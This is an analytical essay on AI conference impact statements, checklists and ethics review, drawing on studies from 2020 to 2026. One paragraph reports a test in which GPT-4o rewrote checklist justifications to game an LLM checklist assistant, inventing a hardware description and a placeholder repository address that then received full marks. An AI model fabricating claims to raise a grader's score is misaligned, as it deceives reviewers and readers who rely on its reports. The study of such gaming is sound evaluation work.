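In 2024, NeurIPS tried giving authors feedback on their checklists before they submitted. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, built a website where volunteers could upload a draft paper with its completed checklist. By then the checklist had 15 questions, including one on whether the paper discussed both positive and negative societal impacts. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and justification, and the official guidelines. It returned comments and a score, which the website showed as green for "no significant concerns" or orange for "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw the results. NeurIPS announced the tool eight days before the abstract deadline, so it could influence the write-up much more easily than the research.

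The organisers received 539 responses to a registration survey and 234 uploads covering 184 papers. Only 63 people completed the follow-up survey, of whom 70% found the tool useful and 70% planned to make changes. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. The complaints about strictness are understandable, since every upload received orange marks on at least eight questions and more than half received them on twelve or more. Five authors said the advice was useful but they had no room left on the page.

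Goldberg and colleagues could see what changed in the 40 cases where authors uploaded the same paper again. In 39 cases they had changed at least one justification, and in 22 at least one answer. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "NA" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of impact, noticed one that was already there, or just changed the answer.

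Of the 35 survey responses that described specific planned changes, 14 were about fuller justifications and six were about more detail on experiments, data or computing. Harm to society was not among the main themes. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the feedback prompted authors to reflect more deeply on their work, but authors who only wanted to turn an orange mark green would also have written longer justifications. Because the study had no control group, the researchers did not claim that the tool had caused the revisions.

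The tool was least reliable on ethics. When Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers, the scores for 14 questions varied less between runs than between papers. The exception was the question on whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, where scores varied about as much between runs on the same paper as between papers.

They also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in up to three attempts without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o had made up a hardware description and a placeholder address for a code repository, and the assistant gave both full marks.

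### Statements written by AI

Many authors now use AI to write much more than a checklist. In June 2026, the chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) published results from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that classifies a paper in stretches of about 250 to 350 words. The share of position papers with at least half their stretches flagged rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. In samples of 996 submissions per year to the evaluations and datasets track, which is closer to ordinary research, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The detector flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT to that extent, and in a small test it did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing.

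These figures are for whole papers. No one appears to have published figures for impact statements or checklist answers alone, which would be hard to measure because many are so short. When the chairs ran the detector on stretches of about 50 words, it flagged only 62% of the text in ten papers that ChatGPT had written. Still, authors who let a model draft their main argument probably used one for the impact statement too.

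Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 computer security researchers about ethics rules at their conferences. One of these conferences, USENIX Security, made an ethics section mandatory for 2025 and rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would lead people to have language models write these sections without considering the issues in depth. This is a prediction, but researchers have an incentive to do this when a conference punishes a missing section and rarely examines the contents.

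The case for mandated reflection depends on authors having to think in order to write. An author can now skip the thinking by asking a language model to write the impact statement, and the result may well be better than what they would have written just before the deadline. Readers could then learn about more risks even though authors had considered fewer. In 2020, a specific and well-argued statement was decent evidence that somebody had thought about the subject. It is much weaker evidence now, which makes it harder to measure reflection by reading statements. The change probably matters less at ICML, where authors who did not want to think could already paste in the default statement.

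AI could also make reflection easier. A model's draft may include a harm the author had missed, which the author can learn about by reading it carefully. Some of the interns who tried the template suggested adding generative AI to help them brainstorm. A team could brainstorm this way while planning a project, when the ideas might still affect the design, but a rule about what a finished paper must contain gives them no particular reason to do it that early.

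The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. For 2026, it said it would reject papers whose authors used these models extensively without disclosing it. An author can comply by disclosing the use and checking the generated statement for false claims, without considering whether it leaves out the worst risk.

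## Which risks the 2020 statements disclosed

Two teams have studied the text of the 2020 statements on a large scale using content analysis. In this method, researchers choose the texts, define categories such as "mentions privacy", decide which categories apply to each text, and count how often each one comes up. A computer search for particular words can cover thousands of texts, but it will miss a privacy risk that an author describes without using the word. A human reader would catch it, but works more slowly and may disagree with another reader about borderline cases.

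Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings, mostly by computer. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements. Both studies cover only accepted papers, which made up a fifth of submissions. They leave out the statements in the other submissions, including those in the four papers that the chairs rejected on ethical grounds.

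### Opt-outs and length

Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt. They read the other 361 and classed 185 papers, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs. They found 74 cases hard to decide, for example when authors wrote only that their method "brings risk", and counted 45 of these as opt-outs. Counting none of the 74 would have made the rate 7%, and counting all of them would have made it 11%, so the borderline cases matter little.

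The 60-word rule matters more, because a hundred words on how a result will help other machine learning researchers would count as an attempt, even though they disclose nothing about society. Some authors wrote only about effects on their technical field. The share of papers that disclosed no risk must therefore be higher than 10%, but the opt-out rate doesn't show how much higher.

| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
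|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Opt-out rates differed between fields roughly as the organisers should have wanted, with the researchers furthest from any application opting out most. Three-quarters of theory papers still included a real attempt at a statement, although NeurIPS had let theorists opt out.

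The median statement had 138 words, and a few very long ones raised the mean to 169. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example, and more than half of the statements were shorter than that. Among applied papers, statements in those on health averaged 265 words. The average was 340 for natural language processing (223 without GPT-3) and only 166 for computer vision, a gap that Ashurst and colleagues found a little surprising. Statements in papers with only US affiliations averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for those with only Chinese affiliations. This could reflect different attitudes to ethics, or just the effort of writing in a second language.

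### What the word counts can show

Ashurst and colleagues listed the most frequent words in the statements, leaving out fillers such as "the", and picked out those related to society. "Bias" and "biases" together appeared 641 times, "privacy" 403 times, "fairness" 243 and "safety" 202. Among words for areas of application, "medical" was the most frequent, with 238 uses, and "surveillance" appeared 79 times.

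These figures count every use of a word, so they don't show how many papers raised a topic. The GPT-3 statement alone accounts for more than 1% of all the text. But the counts do set upper limits. If "safety" occurred 202 times, at most 202 papers (11%) contained it, and probably far fewer, because people who discuss safety tend to use the word more than once. Likewise, no more than 6% of papers contained the word "malicious".

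Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors gave good and bad outcomes equal attention. They took synonyms for "positive" and "negative" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted how often authors used them without negating them. The average statement contained 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones. They did the same for "strength" and "limitation" and found averages of 1.3 and 0.6 terms per statement. 63% of statements contained no synonym for "limitation".

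They call these counts a crude proxy, because authors can describe a benefit without using any of the words on the list. For example, someone who writes that a method could be useful in hospitals presumably means this as a benefit. The same problem affects harms. A warning that criminals could copy a customer's voice to empty a bank account contains no obvious synonym for "negative". A statement can also use the word without disclosing any harm, as in a promise to consider "positive and negative impacts". So although 80% of the statements had at least one negative term, the share that named a harm could be quite different.

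Nanayakkara and colleagues also found, when they read the statements, that they emphasized benefits over harms, which makes this finding more credible. Some authors left out negative impacts, mentioned them only briefly, or declared that there were none. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the broader-impact sections of grant applications, which are often meant to advertise benefits.

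### What the hand coding found

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, a form of content analysis in which researchers label passages as they read and then group similar labels into themes. Of the 300 statements, 24% raised bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand why a model gave its answer) each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%.

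For a random sample of 300, the margin of error on the largest of these figures is about five percentage points. That is too wide to rank bias, robustness and privacy against one another, but all three clearly came up more often than the environment or labour. The themes cover both good and bad impacts. For example, a statement that a method makes image recognition more robust counts under robustness but discloses no risk. The share of papers that warned about each topic is therefore probably lower than these figures.

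The statements also varied in how specific they were and in how they expressed uncertainty. In an earlier, smaller study, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 accepted papers that authors had posted online before the conference. One team admitted that the impact of its mainly theoretical work was difficult to ascertain. Another was sure that if its method failed, it would confuse engineers but have no negative ethical or social consequences. Boyarskaya and colleagues welcomed the first statement and classed the second as overconfident. They added that admitting uncertainty can be a pitfall too, presumably when authors say only that the future is hard to predict.

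Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at how authors recommended reducing harm and who they expected to do it. Recommending a mitigation is easy when someone else has to carry it out. In the 35 preprints, Boyarskaya and colleagues found authors who blamed biased inputs, engineering mistakes or malicious users but ignored how the method itself might be prone to misuse. Other authors used the statement to promote their work, or assumed that research on defending models against attack was good by definition.

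Boyarskaya and colleagues also found some better statements. Some authors considered whether a remedy might create new risks, and one team pointed out that its method could hurt people who earn money by labelling data on crowdsourcing sites. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often authors raised such points. Some authors may also have revised their statements before the final version.

### A specific statement and a generic one

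*Flexible mean field variational inference using mixtures of non-overlapping exponential families* (Spence, 2020) presents a way to fit certain statistical models quickly and accurately. One test case is polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or disease. Spence says in the impact statement that the paper's main contribution is theoretical, so a one-line opt-out would probably have been acceptable.

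Spence explained that most genetic studies use people of European ancestry, which makes genetic scores more accurate for them and could widen health disparities once doctors start using the scores. The method works equally well on data from any group, so collecting more diverse data would help. Spence also warned that scores for traits such as sexual orientation or educational attainment could enable genetic discrimination or add to public misconceptions.

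A hospital considering such a tool would learn from this to ask whose genes went into the model, and to test the tool on its own patients before relying on it. Spence ran the experiments on simulated data, so the hospital can't use them to determine how large the gap in accuracy is.

*Noise2Same* (2020), a paper on cleaning up grainy images without clean examples to learn from, discloses only a generic risk. Nine of the ten sentences in its impact statement describe the method or its benefits to photographers, microscopists and others. In the tenth, the authors say that if the method fails, it "could potentially lead to biases or failures" in whatever people have built on top of it. That is true of almost any machine learning method, and Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss the statement's vagueness.

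The impact statement doesn't help a biologist judge whether the method might erase a real structure from a microscope image, but the rest of the paper does. The main theorem assumes that the noise averages out to zero and is independent from one pixel to the next, so the biologist should be careful with a microscope whose noise comes in stripes. In the reported results, methods trained with additional images still performed better, especially on the microscopy data and one set of photographs. Yet according to the impact statement, good denoising removes the need to capture high-quality data directly, so a reader who relied on that statement would be more confident in the method than one who read only the results.

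The *Noise2Same* statement is also the longer of the two, so length is a poor guide to how much an author has disclosed.

### Whether readers learned anything new

Spence cited published research for the main risks, so specialists in genetics already knew about them. But the paper appeared at a machine learning conference, where readers interested mainly in the theorems might never have heard that the scores work less well for most of the world's population. Whether a statement disclosed anything new therefore depends on the reader. Hecht and colleagues had asked authors to start with harms that the press had already covered, and by that standard a known risk is worth disclosing to readers who may not have heard of it.

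Prunkl and colleagues had hoped that authors would spot risks that outsiders could not. The content analyses show little sign of this, since the most common themes were ones that researchers already discussed widely. However, neither team tried to measure novelty, which would mean comparing each harm with everything published before it.

It may also be unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee how their work will be used. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of programs that judge whether a product review is favourable, which other people later used to predict suicidal intent. They also quote the technology scholar David Collingridge's principle that changing a technology's course is easy early on, when the need is hard to see, but has become expensive by the time the need is obvious.

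Authors are also likely to notice some people's problems more readily than others'. Two-thirds of the 2020 papers had at least one author at a North American institution, and only three had one in Africa. More than 28% had an author at Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley, so any blind spot at those places would affect a large share of the statements.

A commenter on Hullman's post asked what evidence there was that the statements had done anything but add boilerplate to papers. Hullman replied that her research had not exactly concluded that they didn't work, and that many people saw the evidence so far as positive, though she doubted that writing them was useful.

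The commenter's charge is too strong. Spence's statement isn't padding, and Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors used the unlimited space to discuss several risks in detail. Since a good statement did little to help a paper get accepted, their effort is fairly good evidence of sincerity, though a company might also want to look responsible. The commenter is probably right that much of the text was boilerplate. Half the statements had 138 words or fewer, and some of the longer ones, such as that of *Noise2Same*, were boilerplate too.

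### A later check on AI music

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, a later study by Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, gives some idea of whether the same habits persisted beyond the first year in one subfield. It covers the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, which offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Eight of the 37 did little more than report approval by a university ethics board, describe their data or say that they saw no problem. The other 29 (22% of all papers) discussed a possible harm. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

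The harms were more closely tied to the field, however. Of the 29 statements, 13 raised copyright infringement, eight the displacement of workers, seven cultural appropriation and five the imitation of people's voices. At NeurIPS, only 6% of the sampled statements had mentioned labour. Part of the difference must come from the subject, since a program that composes songs competes with musicians in a way that an optimisation method doesn't. The four years in between probably mattered too, because by 2024 companies were selling music generators to the public.

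Authors apparently have to be asked about misuse before they discuss it. At NeurIPS in 2020, some authors worked through the template's suggested points one by one. Something similar happened at NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, where ethics statements are compulsory and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 included one. The instructions there mention funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote about those topics and little else.

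Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging the possibility. Prunkl and colleagues had predicted this, but the difference between two out of 13 and 13 out of 29 could be due to chance. Six of the 13 statements did assure readers that the authors had obtained their data legally, so those authors had considered the subject, but they wrote about it to defend themselves, as Barnett and colleagues say of many of these statements.

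### Severe risks

Neither of the two NeurIPS content analyses has a theme for misuse that could kill large numbers of people, such as help with biological weapons, or for humans losing control of AI systems. "Safety" and "robustness" come closest, but both words can also refer to ordinary failures, such as a robot arm that doesn't stop when somebody walks past. The list of common application words in Ashurst and colleagues' study ends with "industry", at 73 occurrences. "Military" and "weapons" would presumably be on the list if they had appeared more often than that, so each was probably used in no more than about 4% of papers.

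Some statements may still have raised these risks. A topic absent from 300 random statements could occur in about 1% of all statements, or 19 papers, and a few scattered mentions might not have been listed as a separate theme. Ashurst and colleagues published the full set of statements, so anyone could search it for such mentions.

This seems consistent with the complaint by Boyarskaya and colleagues that some authors thought of harm only in terms of war, government or "mass disaster", because the examples they give suggest that authors mentioned such harms in order to rule them out. In one, the authors describe their work as academic and say that it poses no foreseeable risks to defence, security or other sensitive fields. An author who counts only disasters as harm can call nearly any paper harmless and ignore lesser damage to individuals.

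Authors could have found the severe risks in the literature. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which appeared in June 2020, is about AI systems that could lead to an irreversible loss of control for humanity, and it drew on several years of earlier writing. In the authors' defence, few of the 1,898 papers described anything that could plausibly contribute to such an outcome soon. A paragraph on human extinction in a paper about convergence rates, for example, would have been the kind of speculation that critics of the requirement feared.

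This defence is weaker for the 183 papers on reinforcement learning and planning. Reinforcement learning trains systems to act by trial and error, and researchers had already described how it can go wrong, for instance through reward hacking, when a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. Authors could have discussed such failures without predicting a catastrophe. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does raise human control, citing in its checklist a passage on the risk of accelerating autonomous systems without adequate oversight. But it is a single paper, and AI agents were much less advanced in 2020.

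The share of papers that mention risks of this kind is a poor measure of disclosure. If the few authors whose systems could help someone make a biological weapon wrote about that risk, it would hardly matter if 99% of authors did not. To check whether those few did, researchers would have to pick out the most dangerous papers first and then read their statements, and neither team designed its study that way.

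## How disclosure differed before, during and after the NeurIPS mandate

NeurIPS required a separate impact statement in 2020 and dropped the requirement in 2021, which gives researchers something close to a natural experiment. If the requirement made authors write about social impact, the share of papers that discuss it should have risen in 2020 and fallen in 2021. The share did fall in 2021, when Liu and colleagues found a discussion of impact in only 768 accepted papers, or 32.9%. About 90% of the papers accepted in 2020 had made some attempt at a statement.

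Such a large fall in one year leaves little doubt that most authors had written their statements because NeurIPS required them. It is much less clear how many warnings readers lost, since many of the 2020 statements contained hardly any.

### Before 2020

The period before the mandate is the hardest to measure, because papers had no standard place to discuss broader impacts. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues checked 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers for, among other things, any discussion of negative potential. The comparison below does not include their figure, which would be an imperfect baseline because highly cited papers are unusual and the sample is small. If ten of the 100 papers had discussed a harm, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 17%, even for highly cited papers alone.

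Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that few authors discuss negative impacts or limitations voluntarily. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* cites an earlier review of research on generating audio, in which fewer than 10% of papers discussed any negative impact. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 10% of papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, had a section on limitations when it was optional. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022, and 97.8% of that year's papers included it.

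A limitations section describes weaknesses in the research, which technical authors find easier to write about than harm to society, so the ACL and EMNLP figures can't serve as a baseline for NeurIPS. They do show how much a mandate can change disclosure habits within a year, in the opposite direction from the change at NeurIPS in 2021.

### How Liu and colleagues found the 2021 discussions

From 2021, NeurIPS authors could discuss impact anywhere in the paper, so Liu and colleagues could not rely on headings to find these discussions. They wrote a program that searched the text of all 2,334 published papers for five phrases: "broader impact", "broad impact", "societal impact", "social impact" and "negative impact". Where it found one, it copied everything from that point to the next section heading, which it recognised by the font. They also ran it on PDF appendices. They treated papers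 with none of the phrases as having no impact statement.

They checked the program by comparing the extracted text with the original for 72 papers and by reading a dozen of the 1,566 papers in which it had found nothing. None of the dozen discussed social impact. The closest ones mentioned real-world uses in the introduction, as a reason for doing the research.

Only twelve papers were checked, so the count could be much too low. If 22% of the 1,566 had contained a discussion, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of picking twelve that did not. The count would then have missed about 345 papers, enough to raise the total from 33% to 48%. The real number is probably closer to 33%, because most people who write about harm to society use at least one of the five phrases. But the count would have missed a paper whose author wrote only that stalkers might misuse a method.

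The program could also count papers that didn't discuss negative impacts. The 2021 checklist included a question about "potential negative societal impacts", so a paper that printed the checklist would match even if the answer was "n/a". Liu and colleagues don't discuss this, but it can't have happened in most papers, since two-thirds of them did not match. Anyone who repeats the count on recent papers, which all include the checklist, will have to remove it first, or the program will report a discussion in nearly all of them.

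### What the 2021 authors wrote

Liu and colleagues then read a random 30% of the statements, 231 in all. Although NeurIPS had asked only about negative impacts, 36% discussed positive ones. The vast majority of those also mentioned some harm, and only two statements claimed that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

Some authors attributed potential harm to what other people might do with their work, warning about malicious users in 14% of statements and about inappropriate applications of the method in 18%. In another 7.8%, authors wrote that theoretical work has no social impact. Authors repeatedly named the same few dangers, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though one team wrote that their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons.

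Authors often left the problem to practitioners or future researchers. Others argued that their paper raised only the problems common to its subfield. In one paper on clustering, a technique for sorting data into groups, its authors acknowledged that clustering raises issues of fairness and privacy, but did not expect their work to add anything "beyond what is already known". This may well be true of each paper on clustering, but if every author says it, nobody deals with fairness or privacy.

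Only 26 statements (11%) included a proposed mitigation, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. The proposals varied a lot in quality. One team working with hospital data listed technical settings that would make a privacy attack harder. Another wrote that somebody should ensure its method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts", without suggesting how.

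Multiplying the two shares (2.2% of 32.9%) gives an estimate that about 0.7% of the conference's 2,334 papers, or about 17, reported a mitigation that their authors had carried out. Because the 2.2% rests on five cases, its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.9% to 5%. The number of papers could therefore be between 7 and 38, but even 38 would be less than 2% of the conference.

Seventeen is too high an estimate of what the rules achieved. In one of the five cases, the team noted that training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, takes a lot of energy. The mitigation was their own algorithm, which needs much less computation. Researchers have many other reasons to make algorithms faster, so this team would probably have done so anyway.

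However, 17 is probably too low an estimate of how many teams took precautions, because Liu and colleagues coded only the passage that the scraper had extracted. A team that blurs the faces in its dataset will normally say so where it describes the data, and a team that tests its model for bias will report the test with the other results. Neither would count unless the team mentioned the precaution again in its discussion of impact. Finding these cases would require reading whole papers.

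### Comparing 2020 with 2021

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compulsory statement on good and bad outcomes | Checklist question on negative impacts |
| Accepted papers | 1,898 | 2,334 |
| Source | Ashurst and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| What counted | Any statement over 60 words, and shorter ones that looked like real attempts | Any passage containing one of five phrases |
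| Papers that counted | 1,713 (90%) | 768 (32.9%) |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words, in the main text |

The two percentages measure different things. If Liu and colleagues had run their scraper on the 2020 papers, it would have matched almost all of them, including the opt-outs, because the compulsory section was called "Broader Impact". If Ashurst and colleagues had applied their definition to the 2021 papers, they would presumably have excluded some of the statements that theory has no impact. Excluding all of them would lower the 2021 figure to about 30%. But the choice of definition can't explain the fall, because even if the scraper missed 345 papers, the share still dropped by about 40 percentage points.

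In 2021, NeurIPS still required every author to say in the checklist whether the paper discussed negative impacts, and some presumably added a paragraph so that they could answer "yes". The share might have fallen further if NeurIPS had dropped the subject entirely.

Liu and colleagues did not count the checklist answers, which are a poor guide to disclosure anyway. One reason is that a paper can answer "No" to the question on broader impacts and still name possible harms in its explanation. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), a preprint on designing AI chips, answered "No" in its NeurIPS checklist, then explained that a discussion could have mentioned greater use of energy-hungry AI systems and overreliance on simulations.

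In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists from EMNLP 2025, which included a question about whether authors had discussed potential risks. They report that 53% of authors dismissed this question. Some who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details, and about one in six of those who answered "no" gave no reason. Authors also contradicted themselves in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, for example by saying that they had neither used nor created any data or software and then that they had documented it.

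*Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, a bachelor's thesis (Lupșa, 2025), examined 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers published since 2020 and found that a clear majority had a section on broader impact. Only about 28% of the 49 dated from 2020, so Lupșa concluded that the practice had outlived the mandate. The result may still be compatible with the fall. If all of the roughly 14 papers from 2020 had the section, a bare majority of 25 would require only 11 of the 35 later papers, or 31%, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found. Lupșa's majority was probably larger than that, but researchers who write famous papers may also be more likely to include the section because they expect more scrutiny than most.

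### Did readers lose warnings or padding?

The fall could mean that the mandate had produced useful disclosure, which authors stopped providing once NeurIPS no longer required it. Alternatively, authors may have dropped the statements at the first opportunity because most had contained little information. Supporters of a mandate would probably prefer the first reading, but both imply that the mandate had not persuaded most authors that such a discussion belonged in their papers.

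The second reading is quite plausible. NeurIPS stopped asking about benefits in 2021, so authors who had written only about benefits no longer had a reason to write anything. Some of the theorists who wrote statements in 2020, when they could have opted out, presumably did so out of duty, and readers lose very little when people like that stop.

But authors probably dropped more than padding. Even if every 2021 statement named a harm, except those that declared theory harmless, only about 30% of papers would have disclosed one that year. Disclosure therefore held steady only if no more than 30% of the 2020 papers named a harm, which is a third of those that attempted a statement. Yet 80% of the 2020 statements used at least one word meaning something like "negative". Even allowing for statements that only denied any negative impact, it would be surprising if so few had named a harm.

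Limitations sections at ACL and EMNLP also suggest that compulsory text can have substance. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to label the kinds of limitation that authors admitted. In 2021, when the section was voluntary, EMNLP papers that included one mentioned an average of 1.7 kinds. In 2022, when it was mandatory, the average was 2.5, even though the median section was slightly shorter. The researchers caution that the spread of large language models at about the same time may explain some of the changes in content. A section can also list more kinds of limitation without describing any of them well.

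The page limit was probably not the main reason authors left warnings out in 2021, since most authors at the music conference ISMIR wrote no ethics statement even when they had an extra page for one. But the discussion now counted towards the limit, and about 19% of the papers with a discussion had it only in an appendix, which did not count. This suggests that the limit mattered to some authors.

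The mandate probably increased the number of papers that named a harm, and it increased the number that contained a paragraph about society by much more. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same people wrote in 2020 and 2021, since many published at NeurIPS in both years. If those who wrote nothing in 2021 had written vague statements in 2020, and those who continued had written specific ones, then the end of the mandate mostly removed padding. Ashurst and colleagues have released the 2020 statements and the 2021 papers are public, but nobody appears to have made this comparison.

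It is also unclear why a third of authors carried on. They may have picked up the habit in 2020, been reminded by the checklist, or become more worried about AI. If fewer than 10% of NeurIPS papers discussed harm before the mandate, as in the neighbouring fields, then such discussion had become more common by 2021. The figures can't show how much of that increase was due to the 2020 mandate.

### How many ICML authors use the default statement

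ICML made the opposite change, moving from a question in its 2023 guidelines to a compulsory statement in 2024. Authors can comply without disclosing anything by pasting in the default statement. No one appears to have published the share who do this in any year, but it is probably higher than the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, because ICML made opting out easier.

A researcher could do the count without much difficulty by downloading the papers published from 2024 onwards, extracting the section headed "Impact Statement", and comparing it with the default wording. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because authors edit the default and ICML corrected its grammar in 2026. It should also separate authors who used only the default from those who added their own text.

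A simple search for the default sentence would miscount some papers. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that build their own software tools, still has ICML's template instructions in place of an impact statement. Those instructions quote the default sentence in full, so a search would count the paper as using it, although its authors seem not to have written a statement at all. Reading a random sample of 300 statements would catch such cases and give the overall share to within about six percentage points.

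The result would mostly describe accepted papers because, as Nishi and colleagues point out, ICML and NeurIPS release rejected papers only when the authors agree. For accepted papers, a researcher could compare the original submissions with the final versions to see how many authors replaced the default with a real statement during review. Running a scraper like Liu and colleagues' on the 2023 papers could provide a baseline, although many ICML authors had by then written statements for NeurIPS.

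The share among papers with an obvious route to misuse would be more informative than the overall share, but researchers would have to agree on which papers qualify. ICML's copyright rule allows a more objective test. A paper that reports training a model on copyrighted material but contains only the default statement has broken that rule, regardless of what its authors believed about the risks.

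## What ethics review asks for and what it changes before publication

An author who writes nothing about harm, or pastes in ICML's default statement, usually gets no follow-up. But if a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review, people with relevant expertise read it and can ask for changes before publication. Ethics review is separate from the impact statement, so a change it causes is not evidence that the statement works. However, ethics reviewers sometimes ask authors to add a missing discussion of harm, and they can also ask for changes to the research.

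### From a flag to a decision

In 2021, a technical reviewer at NeurIPS could flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form and choosing areas of concern, such as privacy or legal compliance. An algorithm then matched the paper with two of 105 ethics reviewers, according to Bengio and colleagues' account of that year's process. The ethics reviewers joined the discussion of the paper, and its authors could reply to them. If the ethics reviewers raised a serious problem, the program chairs and the ethics review chairs decided whether to accept the paper, reject it, or accept it on the condition that its authors first made specified changes.

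In 2020, the chairs sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. The 2021 chairs sent every flagged paper, because they wanted the advice to also help people whose papers were rejected.

Ethics reviewers have little time and start late in the review process. The 2024 timetable from the ethics review co-chairs gave them 16 to 26 July, a period that began eight weeks after the submission deadline and four days after the main reviews closed (Chen and Lakkaraju, 2024). For 2026, NeurIPS scheduled ethics review for 6 to 20 July, plus an emergency period for late requests (NeurIPS, 2026).

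### Outcomes by year

The 2020 figures come from the program chairs' report, as quoted in Computational Complexity (2021), and the 2021 figures come from Bengio and colleagues. The numbers of flags for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), and the number for 2024 comes from NeurIPS (2024). A dash means NeurIPS does not appear to have published a complete figure.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Accepted conditionally | Rejected on ethical grounds |
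|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – (13 reviewed) | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | – | – |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | – | – |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | – |

The 2021 row leaves out the datasets track, where reviewers flagged ten more papers and NeurIPS rejected one partly for ethical reasons. The 2022 to 2024 rows include that track.

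NeurIPS sent 13 flagged papers to ethics reviewers in 2020 and 265 in 2021, but the number it rejected or accepted conditionally on ethical grounds fell from 11 to nine. This is probably because the conference would otherwise have accepted the 13 papers from 2020, while it would have rejected most of the 265 anyway. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers in 2021, or about 42, and imposed conditions on eight of them. Those eight were roughly a fifth of the flagged papers it accepted but only 0.3% of all accepted papers.

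The sources disagree on how many papers were flagged for ethics review in 2022. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, the ethics review chairs, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in total. A year later, NeurIPS gave 362 and 112, 474 in total, in a table it labelled preliminary. Neither source explains the difference. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged datasets papers. They considered two of these minor, 25 serious and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They did not report what the track chairs decided or give a similar breakdown for the main track.

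The rate of flags fell in 2023, which that year's chairs took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the chairs had also begun to require main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern, and in 2022 reviewers had named none for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. Without those 80, the main-track rate would have risen from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The overall rate reached a new high in 2024, but reviewers may have learned what the flag was for or seen more papers about systems that the public uses, so the increase doesn't show that researchers had become careless.

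By 2024, NeurIPS had barely enough ethics reviewers for the papers flagged. Giving each flagged paper two reviews would have required about five reviews from each of the 377 ethics reviewers, the most that NeurIPS (2024) had asked anyone to do. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for the following year but not the number of papers they reviewed. No count for 2026 seems to be public.

ICML does not seem to have published figures on ethics flags for any year. Its flags would not be directly comparable with those from NeurIPS in 2021, because under ICML's 2026 rules suspected plagiarism and fraud go straight to the program chairs. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 could flag papers for research integrity, and they did so for 47 papers.

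### Whether another committee would flag the same papers

In 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by assigning 882 submissions to two independent committees. The experiment is also the best test of the ethics flag. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 of the papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

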